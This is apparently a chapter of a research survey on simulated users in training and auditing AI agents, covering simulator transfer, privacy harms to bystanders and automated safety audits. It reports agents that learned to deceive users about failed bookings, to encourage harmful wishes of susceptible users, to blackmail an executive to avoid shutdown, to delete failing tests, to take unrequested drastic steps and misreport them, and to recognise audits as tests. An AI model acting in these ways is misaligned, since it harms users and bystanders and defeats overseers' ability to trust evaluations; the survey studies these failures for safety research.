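A more capable model may not make a more useful simulated user. When Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the persona simulator with newer Qwen3 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the resulting assistants scored 57.5% and 59.2% on WildBench, close to the original 57.7%. With trained simulators, the assistants' scores rose with simulator size, from 60.7% at 7 billion parameters to 61.5% at 14 billion and 64.8% at 32 billion.

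The researchers conclude that only trained simulators benefit from size, but the direct comparisons support this less clearly. Within one series of models, assistants trained against a 32-billion-parameter simulator were compared with assistants trained against a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger simulator's assistant won 53.3% of comparisons when both simulators were role-played and 56.8% when both were trained. Both results have margins of error of nearly 3 points, so each gain is probably real, but the difference between the gains could be chance. The evidence is stronger that training a simulator on human messages matters more than its size. The assistant from the 14-billion-parameter trained simulator won 57.4% of comparisons with the one from the 32-billion-parameter role-played simulator.

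A later experiment found a much smaller advantage for trained simulators. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, researchers at Google and Georgia Tech trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with 4-billion-parameter simulators. The assistant's WildBench score rose from 28.8% to 39.8% with a role-played simulator and to 40.6% with a fine-tuned one, a gap of 0.8 points. Both simulators started from a real user's first message. In the closest comparison from Suh and colleagues' study, the role-played simulator with real opening messages trailed the trained one by 4.9 points. The gap may be smaller here because the models were smaller, or because rewards came after every turn instead of at the end.

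### Testing with unfamiliar simulators

Human trials are expensive, so researchers often use cross-simulator tests instead. Suh and colleagues tested every assistant with every simulator. They also tested the assistants with a second trained simulator, which had not been used to train any of them and was trained on later WildChat conversations with different assistants. The table gives the judges' average scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

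| Simulator in the test | No training | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with role-play, real openings | Trained with role-play, personas | Trained with trained simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Trained simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
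| Second trained simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

All four trained assistants scored about the same when tested against the basic role-played simulator. The bigram simulator in the 2005 flight-booking experiment had also failed to separate good strategies from bad. Against the two trained simulators, the assistant trained with basic role-play and the one trained with the trained simulator scored almost 10 points apart.

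The cross-simulator test gave a plausible ranking of the assistants that people compared but exaggerated the benefit of training with the basic role-play simulator. That training raised the assistant's score by about 12 points even with trained simulators it had not practiced with, yet people did not noticeably prefer the resulting assistant. One likely reason is that the same two judges supplied the training reward and every score in the table, so an assistant that had learned to score well with those judges would keep that advantage with any simulator. On WildBench, with different judges, the gain was only 2.5 points, though the comparison is rough because a point does not mean the same thing on the two scales. A cross-simulator test is therefore more informative if the judge changes too.

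Phan and colleagues ran a larger cross-simulator test with MIMESIS, Meta's trained simulator. They trained one agent with MIMESIS as the user and another with GPT-5.5, then tested both on eight kinds of task, including three that were new to the agents. Nine other models played the user in these tests. Five were general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and four were simulators that other groups had trained. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with each of the nine, and averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5.

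The researchers also used MIMESIS's private reasoning to guide training. A coaching model read that reasoning and the simulated user's next message, then wrote a short note on how the agent's last answer could have been better. Training compared how likely each token of that answer was with and without the note, and gave it a weight of

g = σ(β [log p(token | conversation, note) − log p(token | conversation)]),

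where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the weight responds. Tokens that fitted the coach's advice received more reinforcement. The finished agent worked without notes, and its average rose to 31.1.

These results make it unlikely that the agent learned only MIMESIS's quirks. They are weaker evidence that it would do better with people. The same agents took all nine tests, so an agent that was better for any reason, including a lucky training run, would tend to win every time. The comparison also leaves out the untrained agent, so it doesn't show whether practice with GPT-5.5 helped at all. All nine simulators may also share a flaw that the test can't reveal, as the three in the 2005 experiment did. A trial like Suh and colleagues', with people talking to both agents, would answer most of these questions.

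### A customer who is too predictable

An agent can get worse with other users while its score with the training simulator stays high. Zeng and colleagues produced this effect in customer-service training for LOGIGEN. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent twice with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The only difference between the runs was the customer's temperature, which controls how often a model chooses less likely words. At 0.1, the customer gave nearly the same reply whenever it saw the same conversation, while at 1.0 its replies varied.

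In LOGIGEN's database reward, if D_t is the number of mismatches with the correct final database after step t, the agent's progress is essentially

P_t = 1 − min(D_t, D_0) / D_0,

and a successful action earns P_t − P_{t−1}. An action that reduces four initial mismatches to three earns 0.25. An attempt to break a company rule earns a fixed penalty.

During training, reward rose faster and higher for the agent trained with the predictable customer than for the agent trained with the more varied one. The first agent's τ²-bench scores also held up when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, its score on shop tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The second agent's performance with GPT-4.1 remained stable or improved, and it eventually did better than the first.

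No judge model supplied the reward, so the agent could not have earned it with a persuasive but false account of what it had done. Zeng and colleagues think the agent learned phrasings that drew hints or helpful replies from this particular customer. They don't give examples, though, and the agent may instead have lost the ability to handle kinds of replies it no longer received. Either way, a reliable reward would not have prevented the problem, because the customer still determined which conversations the agent learned from. More varied replies worked here, but the evidence comes from one pair of runs and a single unfamiliar simulator.

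LOGIGEN's main result needs the same check. Its agent scored 79.5% on τ²-bench with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the same model that played the customer in training. GPT-5 scored 80.0% in the same comparison, but with GPT-4.1 as the customer. The main LOGIGEN agent was trained at the higher temperature, so it may also work well with other customers, but only a test with a different customer could show that.

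Training with a role-played user can also make an agent worse. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, trained a small Gemma model to edit documents in conversation with a user. The reward was a score for how closely the final document's wording matched a reference text. This score fell from 32.2 to 26.1 after training with a role-played simulator, but rose to 34.6 with a fine-tuned one. In maths conversations, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 89.3% with the role-played simulator and to 91.5% with the fine-tuned one.

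Wang and colleagues report that role-played users accepted bad answers and gave away the correct ones too early. Giving away answers is the more likely cause of the lower editing score, since the simulated user's approval did not count towards the reward. An agent could learn to wait for the user to reveal the answer instead of asking for what it needs. The fine-tuned simulator was trained on conversations in which a larger Qwen model played the user, so its success doesn't show that human data was necessary.

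The same researchers proved a limit on how far results with a simulator can differ from results with people:

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max Σ (H − i) δ_i

The J's are an agent's expected total rewards with real and simulated users, H is the number of turns, and the sum runs over turns i from 0 to H − 1. R_max is the largest possible reward per turn, and δ_i measures how differently the simulator and people reply at turn i. Early differences raise the limit most because they affect every later turn. If δ is the same at every turn, the limit is 15 R_max δ for five turns and 55 R_max δ for ten. This growth is a worst case that assumes a reward at every turn. If there is a single reward at the end, as in the editing experiment, then by the same argument the limit grows only in proportion to the number of turns.

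Training can also increase δ, which is an average over the conversations the agent would have with people. Changing the agent changes those conversations, and the simulator may be much less accurate in the new ones.

### Letting the simulated user set the reward

Suh and colleagues kept the simulated user separate from the judges, but in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, the simulated user also judged the assistant. Before writing its next message, it recorded a private thought about the assistant's answer and rated the answer from 1 to 5. The assistant was trained to raise its average rating.

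WildChat's users had not left such ratings, so the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer them. Gemini read each conversation, including the user's next message, and wrote what the user probably thought. A simulator trained on these inferences therefore predicts Gemini's estimate of users' satisfaction. Its ratings correlated with the real ones in *SimulatorArena* at 0.38 to 0.40, depending on the simulator's size, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for role-played simulators.

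The simulator's ratings worked about as well for training as a separate judge's. The assistant scored 41.4% on WildBench when rewarded with the simulator's ratings and 41.1% with those of a larger judge model, a difference well within the variation between repeated tests. Dropping the judge reduced the computation by more than half. Even with the role-played simulator, the assistant did no worse when trained on the simulator's ratings (40.5%) than on the judge's (39.8%).

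However, Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the WildBench answers, so the assistant may have received credit for learning Gemini's preferences. The detailed checklists reduce that risk but don't remove it, and no real people tried the trained assistants.

Another weakness of the method comes from its realism. The researchers told Gemini to consider only what a user could notice, such as a wrong format or an ignored instruction, which makes sense for predicting how people react. But a customer who can't see that a booking failed will be pleased to hear that it succeeded, so an agent rewarded for pleasing that customer has an incentive to lie. Without a separate judge, nothing in the reward corrects this.

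Other signals of satisfaction carry similar risks. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) bases its reward on simulated engagement. The paper acknowledges that developers could use such rewards to make a product addictive, but says its aim is long-term satisfaction.

### Learning to deceive simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some users reward harmful behaviour. They trained Llama 3 8B, an assistant model with ordinary safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the assistant held new conversations, and training made highly rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The same Llama model played the user in three of the four settings, and GPT-4o-mini supplied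 the user's feedback in the advice setting.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Supporting a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or put the user off booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user making the harmful choice and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
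| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

In these first experiments, every simulated user gave feedback that the assistant could exploit. That is plausible for the failed booking, since no customer can see the tool's error message, but less so for therapy, where many people would object to being encouraged to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into a susceptible group that rewarded harmful encouragement and a second group that rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while advising the others properly.

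A simple calculation shows why a small group is enough. Suppose a harmful answer earns +1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else, while a sound answer earns 0 from both. If 2% of users are susceptible, giving everyone harmful answers earns 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 on average, so training would discourage it. Now suppose a certain way of talking about oneself appears in 90% of susceptible users and 1% of the others. Among the users who talk that way, the susceptible share is

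(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 65%.

Harmful answers to this group alone earn an average reward of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. If the sign appeared in 5% of the other users, the susceptible share of the group would fall to 27%, and targeting it would no longer increase reward. So the risk depends on both how many users are susceptible and how reliably an assistant can identify them.

In the main experiment, the susceptible users were easy to identify because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written descriptions that made them sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot and made the other users sound independent. The researchers report that targeting also emerged when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. Real users rarely describe themselves so plainly, but an assistant that remembers months of conversations could have other clues.

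Two attempts to prevent these behaviours had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data made little difference in therapy, even when they made up 75% of it. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings but backfired in the booking task. The assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This subtler deception still earned good ratings. In therapy and politics, the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

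Standard tests also missed much of the harm. Training often had no effect on the assistant's scores for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) or toxicity, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. Adding safety examples improved some test scores without making the therapy conversations safer. These tests contained few of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Researchers are now working on measuring and detecting manipulation that targets vulnerable users, judging by the title of *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026).

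The main objection to the study is that the researchers designed the users to reward harm. They call the advice setting unrealistic because its users always had a good experience after a harmful choice. The experiments therefore show what training on exploitable feedback can do, but not how often people give such feedback or how harmful a real product would become. Testing that directly would mean exposing vulnerable people to an assistant that might manipulate them. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions.

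More realistic simulators would not solve this problem. The agent that adapted to one predictable customer lost its advantage when the customer changed. But if a simulator accurately represented the small share of people who reward harmful encouragement, an agent could learn to manipulate them. A cross-simulator test would then count this manipulation as a transferable skill, unless the test also measured whether users were better off.

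### Later results with real people

Meta has since trained a chatbot using a model that predicts users' approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained this model on a million examples from Meta AI to predict whether an answer will receive a heart emoji. For ten versions of the chatbot, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts. This is strong evidence that a model can predict how people will react to new versions of a chatbot, at least for one simple reaction.

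The researchers then added the predicted hearts to rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a randomized live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The larger weight also lowered the model's helpfulness score more than the small one did.

Training the chatbot too hard to earn heart reactions taught it to say needless goodbyes, such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The prediction model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores. Neither fault is as serious as encouraging drug use, but both came from a reward based on real people's reactions.

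El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained small Qwen and Llama models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 personas, who each chose between two messages. Training reinforced the message that the majority preferred. The trained models usually won more often than the untrained ones. GPT-4o also checked the messages for false claims, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour, and found more of these after training in 18 of 20 comparisons.

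The simulated audience predicted people's choices well in the one case El and Zou checked. The trained Llama model's sales pitches won about 55.9% of simulated comparisons with the untrained model's, and people preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

The evidence that this training makes models less honest varies by task. In the case that people judged, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more in 1,024, which could easily be chance. Disinformation rose much more in the Qwen model's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79%, but fell in the Llama model's. People did not compare the social media posts, so the study doesn't show whether the extra disinformation would have won over a real audience.

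## Simulated bystanders and other affected people

An agent's actions also affect people it does not serve, such as the recipient of an email, a colleague, a patient's relative or someone whose data it leaks. In tests, these people often exist only as text in a calendar or a medical record. In other tests, a model plays them and can reply to the agent. Both kinds of test have found that agents often harm these people, but no published study seems to have compared simulated bystanders with real ones in the same situations.

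### A brother's treatment

Suppose Anna asks her agent to move Friday's team meeting and let her colleagues know. Her calendar for that day has the entry "drive Tom to chemotherapy". The agent finds a new time and emails the team that Anna has to take her brother Tom to chemotherapy on Friday. It has done what Anna asked, but it has also revealed to her colleagues that Tom has cancer.

*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes such a disclosure by the type of information (health), the person it concerns (Tom), the sender (Anna, through her agent), the recipient (her colleagues) and how it is sent (a work email). Changing any one of these can change whether the disclosure is acceptable. If Anna's agent had sent the same sentence to Tom's wife, nobody would have minded. The idea comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. In this theory, whether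 a flow of information is acceptable depends on the norms of the setting in which someone shared it.

A test that leaves Tom out can miss the harm. If it includes only Anna, a calendar and a rule that checks whether the meeting moved, it records a success.

If a model does play Tom, it may react too mildly. Simulated customers tend to be too polite, and a simulated Tom may likewise thank his sister for the lift and say he doesn't mind. The real Tom might mind, for example because he had been hiding his illness from a friend on Anna's team.

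The judge may also fail to detect the breach. If it would have written the same email, it may make the same error as the agent and rate the explanation as thoughtful.

These risks compound when a test relies on Tom's complaint. If 60% of such tests include Tom, he objects in half of those, and the judge counts 70% of his objections, the tests catch 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 21% of the leaks. The test's author can instead specify in advance that the email must not reveal Tom's treatment, and have a program search the email for any mention of it. The result then doesn't depend on Tom's reaction or the judge's opinion, but the author still has to realize that the email could affect Tom.

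### Simulated tools, colleagues and customers

ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses GPT-4 to simulate an AI agent's tools. When the agent tries to transfer money, GPT-4 writes what the banking software would have returned. A model then reads the whole run and rates how dangerous it was. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it flagged could really happen. That check did not cover harms the test failed to flag. For example, if the agent sends a rent payment to the wrong person and GPT-4 writes only "payment sent", nothing in the run shows that the landlord is still waiting for the rent.

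*HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used ToolEmu's method and added a simulated user whose private goal may be malicious. GPT-4o played the user, wrote the tools' output and evaluated the agent against a checklist of safe and risky outcomes for each of 132 scenarios. Each of the 12 models tested had 660 conversations, of which 49% to 71% were risky, depending on the model.

In one scenario, the agent had to remove sensitive information from material for a jury. Llama 3.1 70B left in the defendant's views on abortion, which could have biased the jury, while the larger Llama 3.1 405B removed them. The defendant was not part of the conversation, so the harm could show up only in the evaluation.

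Annotators found the simulated users believable in 92% of the 100 conversations they checked, and found no critical errors in the simulated tools in 94%. The overall trends were the same when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user and evaluator, so they probably don't depend on one particular model. The researchers still advise against training agents in HAICOSYSTEM, because an agent could learn to exploit it.

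A successor, *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025), replaces the simulated tools with real software. The agent works with files, a browser and a chat tool, which it can use to message colleagues and customers played by GPT-4o. Among tasks in which the agent reached the dangerous step, a judge model rated Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour unsafe in 49% and that of OpenAI's o3-mini in 73%.

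One of these colleagues is Mark, a sales director who wants the agent to delete the customer support and logistics budgets from a spreadsheet. He has no clearance for this and presents it as temporary tidying. GPT-4o plays Mark, but his profile is the only one in the scenario, so the test doesn't simulate the staff whose budgets would be deleted. A test can therefore include simulated people and still leave out the people at risk.

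Other researchers sort failures by who they harm. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) reports 3,168 runs in which attackers tried to redirect web agents with planted instructions. Attacks that harmed sellers were the most likely to succeed, and a hijacked run typically harmed more than one party. Agents often still completed the original task when the attack targeted the user, so a test that checked only for completion would have counted those runs as successes.

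### People who exist only in records

*PrivacyLens* has 493 cases like Tom's. GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of questions about whether a disclosure was acceptable, but when it wrote the message itself, it leaked the information in 26% of cases. Asking a model how it would act is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behavior.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 newer agents on 117 scenarios, each of which listed details the agent must share and details it must not. On average, the agents leaked at least one forbidden detail in 67.9% of scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the necessary details in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 included them in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%, so an agent can leak rarely and still usually share what it must. The researchers had searched for scenarios in which other models leaked, so these rates are better for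 comparing agents than for predicting leaks in ordinary use.

The harm can also be physical. In *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. According to her client record, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Another page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C. Neither page is alarming by itself. The server's log records whether the agent confirmed the booking, so the test can be scored without a judge or a reaction from Mei.

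Models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 made the harmful booking in 71% to 92% of runs without extended reasoning, and in 18% to 52% with it. They had nearly always opened the page containing the crucial fact, and when they reasoned first, they often wrote down the conflict and confirmed the booking anyway. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, the rate fell to between 1% and 22%.

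Claude and GPT models did much better, making harmful bookings in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of the five versions tested also failed to finish many harmless bookings. GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort was the exception that was both safe and useful, completing 83.6% of the harmless bookings.

The effect of that one sentence suggests that adding a simulated Mei could make the test easier than the situation it represents. She might mention her pregnancy without being asked, much as simulated customers volunteer their order numbers, and the agent would then have less to work out.

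Anthropic's agentic misalignment scenarios, which Lynch and colleagues published in 2025, also rely on people who exist only in text. In the best-known one, an agent that manages a company's email learns that a fictional executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and plans to shut the agent down that afternoon. Of the 16 models tested, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him most often, in 96% of runs.

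Johnson doesn't need to answer, because the agent has already failed the test by making the threat. A later study, *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), scores a similar scenario by having a model sort the agent's actions into blackmail, other coercion, compliance, refusal or a report through legitimate channels. A fixed script also puts every agent in the same situation. But Anthropic deliberately left the agents few other ways to protect themselves, and it acknowledged that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together may have made blackmail unusually obvious. The 96% rate therefore shows what these models could do under pressure, but is little guide to how often an office worker would face blackmail. Some models may also have recognised that they were being tested.

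### What judges notice

Judge models are good at finding a known secret in a message. This holds in *PrivacyLens* and in two later tests, *PrivacyBench* (2025) for personalised assistants and *MuPPET* (2026) for conversations with several people. Judges are less reliable at recognising harm in a long series of actions. The table shows how often their verdicts matched those of human reviewers.

| Test | What the judge decided | Agreement with people |
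|---|---|---|
| *PrivacyLens* | Whether a message gives away a listed detail | 92% |
| *PrivacyBench* | Whether a conversation fully reveals a given secret | 93% |
| *MuPPET* | Whether an answer leaks private information | 94–96% |
| *HAICOSYSTEM* | Whether a conversation was risky, using a checklist | 90% |
| *OpenAgentSafety* | Whether the agent acted unsafely, safely or never reached the dangerous step | 61% |

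In the last test, two experts reviewed 100 runs by GPT-4o. Of the runs that reached the dangerous step, the experts considered 90.4% unsafe, while the judge, GPT-4.1, marked 45.2% unsafe. The judge therefore missed at least half of the runs the experts considered unsafe, even though its prompt described the unsafe behaviour. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that it often overlooked agents that carried out a harmful request without first saying they agreed to it.

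A program that inspected the files and websites afterwards caught some of these misses. For Claude Sonnet 4, the program and the judge each found unsafe behaviour in 49% of tasks, but not always the same ones. In 15% of tasks, the program found damage and the judge found nothing wrong.

### One model that knows every secret

Designers of a simulation with several characters also have to decide what each character knows. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared two approaches. In one, a single model was given both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole conversation. In the other, a separate model played each character and was given only that character's goals and secrets.

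When the characters haggled over second-hand goods, the all-knowing model ended 94% of conversations with a sale, compared with 30% for the separate models. When two strangers tried to find a mutual friend, the all-knowing model mentioned the right name 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% for the separate models. It could name the friend so early because it had access to both lists of friends.

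The study also tested separate models that could see each other's secrets. These did about as well as the single model at finding friends but worse at haggling. Shared knowledge therefore explains the single model's quick success at finding friends, but its easy sales also came from writing both sides of the conversation. The study had no human hagglers, so it can't show which sale rate is more realistic. People who read the conversations found the single model's more natural, another case in which realistic writing concealed an unrealistic simulation.

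A model trained on the single author's conversations can pick up the same fault. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on them, it closed 93% of sales even when neither side could see the other's goal, but it hardly improved at finding mutual friends.

In Anna's case, a single model might play both Tom and her manager. Because the model would already have the information about the chemotherapy, the manager might show no surprise when the email arrived, and a judge could conclude that the chemotherapy was no secret. Keeping each character's information separate, as *HAICOSYSTEM* does for the user and the agent, reduces this risk. *Echoing* (2025) enforces the separation in software, so that agents can't read one another's reasoning or private constraints.

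Separation doesn't determine what a character would have noticed. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) warns against confusing the information available to a person with what the person is aware of. A simulated Tom whose prompt includes the email will always have an opinion about it, even though the real Tom may never hear of it. Zhou, Su and colleagues propose publishing a "simulation card" with each study, and a record of what every character knew would make such problems easier to spot.

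### Checking bystanders against real people

Researchers can compare a simulated user with millions of messages that real users typed. They have no similar data for checking a simulated Tom, because the agent's records contain the email about him but not his reaction. He can't complain if he never finds out about it. Someone who does notice the harm may be unable to trace it. In an example from *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a badly configured price-monitoring agent floods another company's service with millions of requests an hour, and the company can see the traffic but can't tell whose account is behind it. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that an agent does no harm.

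People also disagree about what counts as harm. *PrivacyLens* kept a case only if at least two of three annotators considered it sensitive. Suppose 30% of people would object to a certain disclosure. The chance that at least two of three randomly chosen annotators object is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 22%,

so the test would usually drop a case that upsets nearly a third of the people it happens to. The dataset also covers only American norms. Simulated bystanders may not restore the missing opinions, since models tend to vary less than people and to exaggerate majority views, a concern that *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

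*SEAM* avoids most of this disagreement by using clear dangers. Two annotators reviewed 36 of its 150 rules, and neither would have carried out any of the harmful requests as asked. This makes the score easy to defend, but it is little evidence of how an agent handles contested cases, such as whether Anna's colleagues may know that her brother is ill.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test with real third parties. In it, 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had their own email accounts. One agent refused when a researcher who was not its owner asked for the social security number in an email, but then passed on the whole email, including the number, bank details and medical information. Another sent a researcher the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him. A person can also be harmed without knowing it.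 An agent told a researcher that it had deleted an email containing her secret, but its owner could still see the email.

The people in these incidents were real, but the researchers had invented the medical and bank details. Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses rather than measure how common they are, and they did not repeat the incidents with simulated people.

Researchers could test, without exposing anyone, whether simulated bystanders object to the same disclosures as real ones. They could recruit users along with the friends and relatives who appear in the users' calendars and messages. Before an agent's email went out, the people it mentioned would read what it said about them and say whether they objected. Models playing the same people would review the same drafts. The test would not show how people react after the information has been shared.

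## Automated safety audits and their blind spots

Developers also use simulated people to look for misbehaviour that nobody has specified in detail. In an automated audit, one model plays the user, invents the surroundings, and tries to draw out lies, sabotage or other misconduct from the model under test. These audits have found real failures. A clean result is much weaker evidence, because the auditing model may not have created the right situation, and the model under test may have recognised the situation as artificial.

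### One audit from start to finish

Anthropic released Petri, a leading tool for automated safety audits, in October 2025. Anthropic says it has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An audit begins with a seed instruction, in which a researcher describes what to test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used seeds about impossible programming tasks. The auditor has to ask for a bug fix, include a test that no honest fix can pass, and forbid changes to the tests. The aim is to see whether the model under test, called the target, will cheat.

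The auditor writes the target's standing instructions, defines its tools and sends the first message, perhaps as a programmer with a deadline. The target's files don't exist, so when it opens one, the auditor makes up the contents and returns them as the tool's result. The auditor also makes up the error message when the target runs the tests. It can rewind the conversation and try another approach. After some 30 to 60 turns, a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as sycophancy, citing messages to justify each score. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, lists 38 built-in dimensions.

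Suppose that in real use the target would delete an impossible test and report that everything now passes. The auditor may never discover this if the test it writes is difficult but solvable and the target solves it. The auditor may also write error messages that don't match the code, so that the target identifies the scenario as staged and behaves well. In both cases the transcript contains no failure for a judge to find. If the target does delete the test, the judge may still accept its explanation that the test was out of date. Another judge could catch the failure only in this last case, because the transcript contains it.

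### Failures that audits have found

In a first trial, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Some targets, working for fictional companies, tried to report their employers' wrongdoing without being asked, sometimes even when the seed made the "wrongdoing" harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. The researchers then removed one feature of the scenario at a time. Targets reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act and when the company's leaders were not involved.

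Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes another pattern, in which xAI's Grok 4 took drastic steps nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned. Findings like these are useful even if the scenario is unusual, because anyone can read the transcript and see what the target did. The average scores are harder to interpret because, as Anthropic points out, they depend on how many seeds could provoke the behaviour, a number that is largely arbitrary.

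Audits can also find faults that researchers already know about. In a test by Anthropic, a person working with an automated auditor identified three models that overtly sabotaged work and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only five models, and a model that sabotages work only when it's unlikely to be caught would be harder to find. The test also doesn't show how much the person and the auditor each contributed.

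### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it believes are real and in none of those it believes are tests. If it recognises 80% of audits as tests, the audits will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%.

A target that recognises a simulated programmer may have more information than the auditor intended. This differs from a shared error, where the target and the auditor have both missed the same thing. A second judge may help with a shared error but can't recover behaviour that the target never showed.

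Counting how often a model mentions being tested underestimates how often it recognises a test, because it may not mention what it has recognised. Asking the model to tell tests from real use probably gives an overestimate, because the question prompts it to look for clues.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that leading models, when asked, can distinguish tests from real use well above chance. For four open models, the probability of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation was between 0.78 and 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5. Models also rely on different clues. In one set of professional tasks, GPT-5.4 more often relied on the realistic task itself, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more weight to explicit signs of a test. One model may therefore recognize an audit that another mistakes for real use.

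How often models mention being tested varies between releases. According to the news site Forkast, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment testing in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The newsletter Transformer reported that the later GPT-6 Astra mentioned it much more often than Sol. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being evaluated and did not always state it.

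*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often said it was being tested. OpenAI says such awareness has already affected the results of some alignment tests. A model that recognises a test may not behave better because of it, so researchers also need to check whether behaviour changes when a test becomes more realistic.

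### What more realistic audits reveal

A test can look artificial because of its task or its surroundings. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated the two at the UK's AI Security Institute. They had Petri recreate ordinary tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with similar instructions and tools. The models could barely tell the recreations from the originals, and the best was right 62% of the time. When the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models identified the audits more easily. A more realistic file system can't make the task itself less suspicious, though a model might be just as suspicious of the same task in real use.

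Kissane and colleagues found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared pairs of genuine transcripts, it tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as tests. To measure realism, they paired each audit with a genuine transcript and asked a model which was real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the audit as real, so 50% would mean it can't tell them apart. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, averaged over 50 audits with five seeds about impossible tests.

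The target, Sonnet 4.5, did not cheat significantly more or less often in the realistic audits. But Sonnet 4.5 was also the auditor and the judge of cheating, so any kind of cheating it didn't regard as wrong could be missing from both sets of results. In a scenario about an imminent shutdown, the real materials did not help at first. Rewriting the seed raised the win rate from near zero to 15.0%, and adding the materials as well raised it only to 19.3%.

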